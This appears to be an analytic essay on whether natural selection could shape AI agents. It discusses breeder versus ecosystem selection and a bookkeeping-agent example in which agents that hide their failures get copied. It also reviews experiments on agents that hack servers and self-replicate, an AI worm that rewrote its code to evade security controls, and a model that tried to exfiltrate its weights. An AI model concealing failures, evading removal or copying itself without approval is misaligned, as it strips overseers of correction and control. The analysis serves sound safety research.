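In a lineage of models with the simplest genome, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, since almost any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then used a longer genome with 48 lines that set features such as the model's size and how fast it learned, so that a mutation could make a model slightly better or worse. A population of 100 models competed for a fixed amount of computation, which favored those that copied themselves accurately and with little computation.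 At first only 5.5 percent of offspring were exact copies, and in early generations as few as 7 of the 100 models could reproduce. After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze's software chose parents by how quickly they replicated, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. The offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

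Traits that did not affect reproduction decayed. One line of models could answer 100 factual questions from its genome, but correct answers did not help it reproduce. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the models answered only 84 questions correctly. Safety training could decay in the same way if it did not affect an agent's spread. But this requires imperfect copying, because an agent that copied its weights exactly would preserve its safety training.

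These models had at most 1.2 million parameters, or weights, and Hintze does not claim that today's large models could evolve like this. When he asked nine leading models to write such a genome, five succeeded. But a large model would also have to pass on most of its knowledge by training a successor, which he considers technically and economically infeasible for now. Copying the weights and randomly changing a few takes far fewer resources, but even with tiny models, the populations broke down, stopped changing, or improved a little and stalled. Selection also tends to reduce mutation, because most mutations are harmful, and a language model that reduced its mutation rate to zero would stop evolving.

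### Variation by design

Biological mutations are random, whereas developers change AI systems on purpose. This removes some of the danger, because a developer who notices a harmful trait can remove it from every future copy. But developers increasingly use AI systems to make the changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve, which uses AI to improve programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, test the results and keep successful changes for later generations.

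Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model of a population adapting to a changed environment. With natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Adaptation is faster if individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, because they no longer have to wait for rare individuals to multiply. It is faster still if they also create several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided they learn well enough. Extra variants bring diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, going from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

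Speed helps only if the agents have the right goal. When Lo and Zhao gave the agents a faulty measure of success, more variants made them reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance kept improving. Natural selection acts on real results, so it could eventually correct the error, but perhaps only slowly.

Harris reaches a related conclusion about deception. In his model, AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Fitness may not rise, because programs can keep designing worse successors. But good designs are never lost if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing an exact copy that only ever makes exact copies. Under these conditions, almost the whole population eventually approaches the highest fitness it can reach. If deceiving the evaluators adds to fitness,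 deception approaches its maximum along with real ability.

Suppose evaluators grant an honest program enough computing power for 10 copies. An equally capable program that hides its failures looks better and gets enough for 11. This 10 percent fitness advantage would take it from 1 percent of the population to half in about 48 generations, even though every evaluator is trying to reward ability.

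Harris suggests basing these decisions on automatic tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. He admits that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic grader. His model also assumes that deception and ability evolve independently and that programs don't communicate or react to what people do. He calls his conclusions provisional, but they show that people can select for a trait they don't want even when they control every decision about which systems to copy.

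### How well commercial models fit the theory

Today's commercial models go through few generations. If a developer replaced its main model every four months, 48 generations would take 16 years. A trait that raised fitness by only 1 percent would need about 460 generations, or more than 150 years, to spread from 1 percent of the population to half. Slight tendencies toward self-preservation are therefore very unlikely to accumulate this way before the technology changes completely. But a variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals would spread that far in about seven generations, or a little over two years. Differences that large probably come from ability or price, and a harmful trait could spread with them if the best model happened to have it. Prompts can change much faster than models. A company that replaced its agents' prompts every week would get through 48 generations in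 less than a year.

A popular model also spreads because its developer puts it on more servers for paying customers, not because it copies itself. The developer can retire every copy on the same day and decides what the next version will inherit, so having many copies doesn't guarantee a model descendants. Hendrycks's own example of web browsers illustrates this. Internet Explorer lost its users after it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Browser designs spread because people chose the ones that worked better.

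Hendrycks replies that people's choices are less free than they seem, because companies choose whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little point in separating their choices from natural selection, and writes that nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection. This is a reasonable way to use the term, but it makes the claim that selection shapes AI much less alarming, because customers may well select for obedience, as Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication suggests.

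Selection in the market could still favour agents that are hard to remove. An agent that has kept a firm's accounts for ten years may be so expensive to replace that the firm puts up with its faults. Ordinary software also becomes expensive to replace, though it has no tendency to escape its owner's control. The firm can still switch the agent off if it is willing to pay for a replacement.

These objections are much weaker for agents that copy themselves without waiting for a developer. Such an agent could copy its weights exactly and still change its prompt each time, perhaps using records left by earlier copies. If each generation took an hour, there would be 48 generations in two days.

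## Whether human choice keeps selection under control

So far, people decide which AI systems to copy, though an agent that copied itself every hour could evolve quickly. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that this human choice makes AI development more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild. Breeders have made dogs tame, and if companies and their customers prefer obedient agents, selection should likewise make agents more obedient, however hard the companies compete.

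### What breeding does to animals

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. A population that escapes human control and breeds on its own has "gone feral".

A wild animal that fights for food and guards its own safety tends to leave more offspring, so selection in the wild usually favours selfishness. Among dogs, the same behaviour can lower fitness, because an owner may have a dog that bites people put down or keep it from breeding.

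Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's three conditions. Boudry and Friederich therefore accept that AI systems may meet them too. But they think Hendrycks loses his reason to predict selfishness when he counts breeding as natural selection, because selfishness usually comes from selection without a breeder.

They argue that selection would produce selfish AI systems if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for survival and resources over many generations. They doubt this will happen while people choose which systems to copy, using criteria such as profit, customer satisfaction and safety rules that are unrelated to selfishness or count against it.

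Domestication does not guarantee safety, though. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated, because people would still control their reproduction. Breeding can also be incomplete. An article at Human Progress points out that dogs still occasionally bite, because breeders have not removed all the traits dogs inherited from wolves.

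### Breeder and ecosystem selection

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They write that in ecosystems, even very simple self-copying systems reliably come to cheat, deceive and live off others.

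Engineers already use breeder selection. One of the paper's examples, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, is Promptbreeder, which improves a model's prompts through repeated variation and selection. The paper's example of ecosystem selection is again Tierra, Ray's population of self-copying programs. Parasites appeared in Tierra, their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites evolved.

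The two sides disagree about how close current research is to an ecosystem. *Evolvable AI* treats the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, as a step towards one. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. He is right that this is still breeding, because an agent in that system gains nothing from being good at surviving on the internet if it does badly on the tests.

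### Breeding for intelligence

*Evolvable AI* objects that farmers never had to breed animals for a trait that would help the animals escape. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, and breeding them to be calmer makes them easier to handle. By contrast, according to a figure caption published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI developers will probably select for cognitive capacity, which may weaken their control.

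Boudry replies that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for strength. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for survival or dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess program shows that great ability need not bring a desire to escape, but it can only play chess, so it could not escape even if it had that desire. A company that selects agents for their skill at programming and finding weaknesses in networks gives them the abilities they would need to escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in mainly to learn how a test was graded, and they had not been through thousands of generations of blind selection. Selection for ability can therefore make a failure of control much more damaging without creating any desire to dominate.

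Müller and colleagues add that usefulness and controllability can conflict. For example, a company that selects agents only for finished work will tend to discard those that stop to ask permission.

They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, and cite the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals' behaviour without having a brain. But rabies evolved in the wild, so it is a good example of what ecosystem selection can do, and we can learn little from it about the risks of breeding.

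### A company that keeps its highest-rated agents

Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent. The company runs many versions of the agent with different prompts and asks users to rate each job from 1 to 5. Every month it copies the versions with the highest average ratings and deletes the rest.

The company deliberately selects for accuracy, speed and obedience, and according to Boudry and Friederich, it will mostly get them. A version that ignores instructions or insults its users will soon disappear.

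But users can rate only what they notice. Suppose every version fails at 10 percent of its jobs, and users give 5 for a success and 1 for a failure. A version that admits its failures has an average rating of:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

Another version reports every job as a success, and users notice only 30 percent of its failures. Its average is 4.88, so the company copies it instead. This version could fail at a third of its jobs and still tie with the honest version.

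Flattery could spread in the same way. Boudry himself says that pressure to please people has made AI systems "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Traits that don't affect ratings can spread too. If the highest-rated version also stores clients' passwords in an unprotected file, the company will copy that behavior along with everything else.

Boudry and Friederich would still call this breeding. They quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", and note that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. The results sometimes surprised the breeders, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. A company that discovers a hidden fault in one version of an AI can stop copying that version, just as a breeder can stop growing a poisonous potato.

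They also discuss an agent that works out what its selectors want and hides its selfishness from them. They object that this explanation is circular, since the agent must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. This objection doesn't apply to the bookkeeping agent, which need not be selfish or know how the company chooses. It can be chosen because its prompt makes it sound more successful than it is.

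Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that once a model is in use, how well it deceives people does not affect how much it spreads. That may be true of a model whose developer ignores what happens after release, but it is false of the bookkeeping agents, which are copied because they hide failures.

Even so, the ratings reward only a limited kind of evasion. The version that hides its failures is harder to supervise but no harder to switch off, and it gets no extra copies for resisting deletion or moving to another computer. Premise 4 of the argument, that freedom from human control helps a variant persist, therefore does not hold in this company.

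### Hidden faults and rare ones

The company could catch most of the concealment by having an accountant recheck 200 random jobs from each version. The dishonest version would have failed at about 20 of them. An accountant who recognised only a quarter of those failures would still have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

Rare faults are much harder to find. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well tests can detect rare catastrophes. If a version sends a client's savings to the wrong account once in 100,000 jobs, the accountant's sample has a 0.2 percent chance of including such an error. The company should expect about 100 such errors over 10 million jobs.

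Boudry concedes that this is "probably true, and not without risk", but says that animal breeders had the same problem. The scale is different, though, because a dog with a dangerous temper threatens only the people around it, while a fault in the bookkeeping agent is present in every copy.

Competition can make products safer if customers find out about failures. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which investigate accidents thoroughly and compete on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. But a bookkeeping error, unlike an air disaster, is easy to hide. For competition to have the same effect on the bookkeeping agents, someone would have to audit their work and publish the results.

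### Why imperfect control selects for evasion

*Evolvable AI* also compares limits on AI to antibiotics. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in an infection, but any that resist it survive and multiply. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the paper argues that attempts to control evolving AI, "unless 100% efficient", will likewise select for the ability to evade them.

Suppose a million copies of an agent are running on other people's computers, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. Each clean-up removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The hidden copies would make up 0.5 percent of the survivors after one clean-up, 20 percent after two, and 93 percent after three.

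By then, only about 13 copies would be left if none had multiplied. Resistance becomes a lasting problem only if the survivors can rebuild their numbers between clean-ups. To do that, the hidden copies would need to double each time, while the ordinary ones would need to multiply a hundredfold.

The comparison is therefore strongest for agents that multiply by themselves, as bacteria do. If the bookkeeping company deletes a version but misses 1 percent of the copies, those copies do not multiply, and the company can delete them when it finds them. Boudry agrees that agents reproducing outside human control would probably be very hard to eliminate completely. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, despite centuries of effort.

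A weaker version of the effect can occur even when people control all the copying. A company that tests its agents for deception and keeps those that pass will keep the honest agents and any deceptive ones the test misses. If it retrains the agents that fail until they pass, it may get more of both kinds. But the company can still change the test or withdraw every agent that passed the old one.

The two sides also disagree about whether borrowing between developers weakens natural selection. Boudry and Friederich think it does, because it mixes lines of descent. But bacteria can acquire resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might similarly find and incorporate code that helps it replicate. Borrowing therefore seems unlikely to prevent selection among AI systems. It could also spread safety improvements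 faster, as long as people choose what to borrow.

### Many breeders

No company controls who copies an open-weight model. *Evolvable AI* argues that when users, hobbyists and competitors all choose which variants to keep, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of people making separate decisions. He thinks people's varied preferences make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

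The paper also warns that later users can undo a developer's selection for docility. A social media platform may select for agents that keep people online, and criminals may select for agents that are good at attacking. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He says such selection can do great harm, but that the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

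Boudry is right that users who select AI agents are still acting as breeders, even when there are many of them, but they cannot jointly decide to end a dangerous line of agents. If one user in 10,000 wants an agent that evades safety filters, the other 9,999 cannot stop that user from copying it. One user could also release an agent that copies itself. Boudry finds it plausible that AI systems reproducing without human supervision are "bound to happen at some point", through accident or malice, although he does not expect a catastrophe.

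### How to recognise ecosystem selection

The clearest sign of ecosystem selection would be a variant that becomes more common while people are trying to get rid of it. Suppose the bookkeeping company withdraws a version, then a month later finds more copies than there were before the withdrawal. The copies spreading fastest are ones whose prompts have changed in ways that make them harder to detect. User ratings could not explain this, since the company no longer offers the version to anyone.

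Ecosystem selection could also begin inside a company that still controls every copy of its agents. If the agents share a memory, a note with an instruction to copy it into new files could spread even if it does nothing for users. In OpenAI's tests, a later group of agents found and used keys and code that an earlier group had left behind, although no one had planned for information to pass between them. That is a kind of inheritance, but selection would require repeated copying in which some notes spread and others disappear.

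Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new copies of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, code or other parts persist in later copies.
- Something produces new variants, such as further training or the system rewriting itself.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as user engagement or success at evading removal.
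- The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or cloud services.

The bookkeeping agents have all of these properties except the first, yet the company still decides which of them to copy. The list is therefore more useful as an early warning than as proof that ecosystem selection has begun. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and other parts that agents can pass on. With those records, investigators could see whether people had chosen the variants that spread.

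Breeder selection describes commercial AI in 2026 much better than ecosystem selection does. Developers choose which models to release and retire, and customers choose which to pay for. According to The Brighter Side of News, *Evolvable AI* acknowledges that open-ended self-improvement still happens only in closed test environments and that no known agent can fully replicate itself. In July, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, but wrote that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution". They think such copying could allow a transition to ecosystem selection.

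### Proposals for controlling copies

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to prevent that transition by keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". As The Brighter Side of News describes their proposals, a person would have to give approval before an agent could deploy or host itself. Developers would track and review the origins of merged models and of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. They would also test routinely for deception, so that deceptive variants lose their advantage.

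Rana and Singh propose making some of this a condition for release. An agent could not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke every variant.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he criticises Müller and colleagues for relying on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. He argues that restrictions can also do harm, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. This objection is a serious one to broad limits on AI, but much weaker against controls on copying. A business has little use for an agent that copies itself without permission, so it would lose little if the law required a person to approve each copy.

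No one can fully control open-weight models that have already been published. Partial control would still help, despite the comparison with antibiotics, because smaller populations produce fewer resistant variants. If each new copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a change that helps it hide, the chance that at least one copy has such a change is 63 percent among a million new copies and 0.1 percent among a thousand.

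## What experiments on self-replicating agents show

A law that requires a person to approve each copy of an agent matters only if agents can copy themselves without help. Premise 5 of the argument, that agents can keep themselves running, also depends on this ability. To replicate, an agent has to get into another machine, move its model's weights, prompt and software there, and start the copy. For the copies to spread, each one has to do the same. In all the main experiments, researchers did part of this work for the agent, and the results depend heavily on which part.

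### Two studies from 2025

In 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks test whether a model can obtain resources, smuggle out model weights, set up a copy on a new machine, and keep that copy running for a long time. Models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website. They struggled to set up copies and to keep access to the machines. AISI concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

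*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups. The scoring is generous because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7 percent chance of success per attempt would solve a task about half the time, and an agent on a stranger's computer might not get ten attempts.

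RepliBench tests each ability separately. An agent that succeeded at each of the four stages 80 percent of the time would complete all four in a row only 41 percent of the time. AISI does not claim that a model able to do every task could replicate from start to finish.

Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*, tested agents on the whole process of copying themselves instead of on separate tasks. They prompted 32 models to replicate themselves, and 11 succeeded. One open-weight model with 32 billion parameters succeeded in 70 percent of attempts. But the researchers gave the agents direct access to the machine that would hold the copy, so the agents did not have to find it or break in, and their task was close to the routine work of moving a program to a new server.

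*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates Pan and colleagues' results as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues did not test most of the tasks that were difficult for models in RepliBench. In both studies, the researchers supplied the goal and the test machines. Neither study showed an agent that obtained its own resources, avoided detection and kept adding computing power without human help.

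AISI's measure of AI models' ability to replicate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, so RepliBench's results for the models of early 2025 are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do.

### Palisade's chain of copies

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, published the first experiment that combined breaking into a server with copying a model onto it. In a single prompt, they named a target server and told an agent to break into it and install a working copy of a model. The server ran a web application with one deliberate and fairly simple weakness. It also had a GPU, the kind of chip that runs large AI models, and enough disk space for the model's weights.

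Nobody defended the server, and it had none of the monitoring or filtering software a real company might use. The application also gave access to a password for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues admit is rare on real servers.

They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

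| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
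| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break in and set up another developer's model. The best rate for an agent that copied itself was 33 percent.

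Counting refusals as failures lowers some of these success rates a great deal. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its rate falls from 19 to 7 percent, and GPT-5.4's falls from 33 to 15 percent. But how often models refused depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone who has an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. The higher rates are therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

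Breaking into a server was often easier for the agents than leaving a working copy on it. Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but left a working copy in only 6 of them. Opus 4.6, released three months later, left one in 29 of 36. Commenting on the study in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet considers this trajectory the part that is "genuinely new".

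Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make copies. In one series, they saved a successful copy of the largest Qwen model and used it to attack a second server, then did the same with a third. The success rate was 19 percent for the first server, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If each copy had only one try, about one run in 1,000 would succeed on all three servers.

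They also launched the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model once on a rented server in Canada and left it alone. It broke into servers in the United States, Finland and then India, with each new copy attacking the next server. Each server had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. They had rented all four servers, planted the weaknesses, and set up each machine so that the same name always led to the next target.

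A population of agents grows only if each copy makes more than one other copy, on average, before somebody removes it. To do that at a success rate of 33 percent, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers. At 6 percent, it would have to attack more than 16. Palisade gave each copy only one server to attack. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers with GPUs that an agent can reach and break into, but they did not test this.

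### A worm on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm that had to find its own targets. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. The worm started on one attacking machine, with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. In each of 15 runs, the researchers told it to take over as many machines as possible and left it alone for seven days.

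On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Its copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of 7.

The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one high-end GPU. Earlier researchers had considered such models too weak for this. Guan and colleagues argue that small models reason well enough but lack technical knowledge and lose track of long tasks, so they wrote software that divides an attack into stages, gives the model the information relevant to each stage and records what has failed. Much of the worm's ability came from this software, which a less skilled attacker would have to reproduce. Guan and colleagues have withheld the details to make that harder.

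Individual attacks still often failed. The worm succeeded mainly because it had many copies, which shared the passwords they found and retried difficult machines until an attack worked. Removing one copy would not have helped for long, because the others could break into the cleaned machine again.

This persistence makes patching, the usual defence against worms, less effective. WannaCry relied on a fixed set of flaws, so a company that patched them was safe from it. Guan and colleagues' worm could try another attack if one failed. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended.

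Most of the machines could not run the model, so copies of the worm on those machines sent their questions to machines with GPUs. At first, these were machines that Guan and colleagues had provided and treated as computers the worm had captured earlier. In the main trials, the targets that counted as having GPUs did not have real ones. The researchers tested the use of captured GPUs separately, with a success rate of 68.8 percent. They write in their abstract that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical", but the main trials are much better evidence that the worm can spread than that it can run on stolen computing power.

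The network was also far easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit. The machines kept ordinary logs, but no person or program acted on them. Guan and colleagues say their trials therefore do not show whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones, or get past active monitoring. Even under these conditions, the worm made only about one new copy every eight hours, whereas WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

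Some of the simplifications put the worm at a disadvantage. The researchers gave it no means of hiding or resisting removal, which a criminal would have no reason to leave out. The agent also rewrote its own code several times to get around security controls after an attack or a copy had failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. Guan and colleagues had expected that the agent might take control of anything inside the virtual machines, so they had put their containment measures outside them.

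### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Palisade's agents and the worm built by Guan and colleagues both needed expensive GPUs, which few computers on the internet have. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published experiments on whether an agent could spread through cheap household devices instead. Tom's Hardware gives the fullest press account in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

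The team tested three parts of the process separately. To find out whether cheap devices can run a useful model, it split a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 20-word sentence would take about a minute.

The team also tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, ranging from hobbyist boards to powerful servers.

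To test the spread itself, the team set up eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and placed an agent on one of them. The agent had to find another device, move files to it, set up a model there and repeat the process. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Five trials are so few that the results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28 percent to more than 99 percent.

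Anthropic supplied the goal and the devices, which had no password protection, so the agent could access them easily. Anthropic did not test the agent against real security controls. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers acknowledged this made the results a best case for the worm.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server. On each device it installed Llama 3.1, a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters. If somebody had switched off that server, the Llama models would have had to continue alone, and Anthropic found no model of that size that could do so.

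### The gap between capable models and cheap devices

None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. Anthropic gave the smaller models a way to ask a larger model for help, but they could not use it well. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also replicate in the simplified tests, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed the individual steps but struggled to complete them all.

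The models that succeed are therefore much too large for the devices. The TV boxes each had 4 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for such a box, but GLM-5.2 at full size would fill the memory of more than 250 of them.

In Palisade's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model copied itself in a third of its attempts, but it ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, 20 times as much as a TV box, and copied itself to a similar machine. It also had only one target at a time. Small models can already replicate between powerful servers under easy conditions, but no experiment has shown one doing so across the cheap devices that are most numerous and worst defended.

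Hintze found a similar difference when he asked smaller models to write the kind of self-copying program that five leading models had written. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters succeeded, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, the best self-copier in Palisade's experiment. None of the 18 compressed models he ran locally, which had up to 30 billion parameters, succeeded. These results only weakly support a size limit, because writing such a program is a different skill from breaking into a server.

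Anthropic projected that a model with about 30 billion parameters could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. It based the projection on models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have predicted the summer of 2027.

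Even if the new model matched GLM-5.2, and so was capable enough to spread among devices without passwords, it would still be slow. Anthropic estimates that its TV boxes would need 71 to 150 hours to set up the 26-billion-parameter model on new hardware, which at 0.39 tokens per second implies roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of work. The 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours, whereas ordinary malware can start working within seconds.

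### Notes passed from copy to copy

In one of Anthropic's tests, each new copy inherited earlier copies' notes on their attempts. The success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. According to Engadget, the copies were getting better at setting up a model on a device, one step of replication.

A change of this size could decide whether a population grows. If each copy tries two devices before someone removes it, a 45 percent success rate means it leaves an average of 0.9 new copies, and the population slowly dies out. At 84 percent, the average is 1.68, and one copy becomes about 13 in five generations.

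The notes resemble inheritance because they persist from one copy to the next and affect how well the next copy reproduces. The first and last generations had identical weights, even though the last was nearly twice as successful.

But this was inheritance without natural selection. The copies improved because each generation wrote down what it learned. In the Price equation, this kind of improvement belongs to the second term, which covers changes made in copying. Selection could easily begin if copies on different devices kept separate notes. Notes that helped copies multiply would then spread, whether or not their advice was what the worm's maker wanted.

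### Whether "self-replicating" is the right word

Michael Bailey, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks Anthropic's framing overstates its results. He has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that knocked large parts of the internet offline in 2016. He told Engadget that "self-replicating" was "somewhat of a misnomer", because the model is split among several devices, none of which receives a complete working copy. He expects that in a real AI botnet, most machines would run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

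Bailey is right about the word, at least for Anthropic's experiment. Palisade's Qwen agents did make complete copies of themselves, though only on machines with suitable GPUs. If only a few machines run the model, defenders trying to stop the spread can concentrate on those. But Guan and colleagues designed their worm to run the model on only a few machines, and its copies could switch to another machine with a GPU when one failed.

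Bailey also points out that the hacking in Anthropic's test was trivial and that adaptable malware is not new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but a person had to prepare a version for each type of chip. Bailey thinks the new part is that an AI agent might do that work automatically, although he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way". The small model ran on eight of nine hardware types, which is some evidence for it, but that model was setting up software on machines it was allowed to use.

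Bailey adds that a botnet able to change its own behaviour, as some worms do, would have to retrain its models, which Anthropic did not attempt. The experiment with notes suggests that he is too strict, because a copy that reads better instructions behaves differently even if its weights stay the same.

The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that hackers already hijack household appliances, and that AI lets them do so "at unprecedented speed and scale". That may well be true of hackers who use AI to write ordinary malware, but it does not fit a worm that needs more than a day to set itself up on each new device. Tom's Hardware suggests that it would be more practical to use conventional code for routine work and a model only for unexpected problems.

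Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon after it published the report, and Engadget raises the possibility that the warning was marketing. Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies are worried about each other's recklessness, though he is not entirely independent because his company works for AI developers. Even Bailey, the harshest of these critics, expects self-replicating models to appear. "I think we'll see them," he said. He disputes what form they will take and how much harm they will do.

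### Where the goal came from

In all these experiments, people told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to try, and measured only the ability. They report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its tests, even as agents got better at it.

Other researchers have provoked such attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. The researchers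 set up these situations to see whether the behaviour would occur, so the percentages do not measure how often it would occur in ordinary use.

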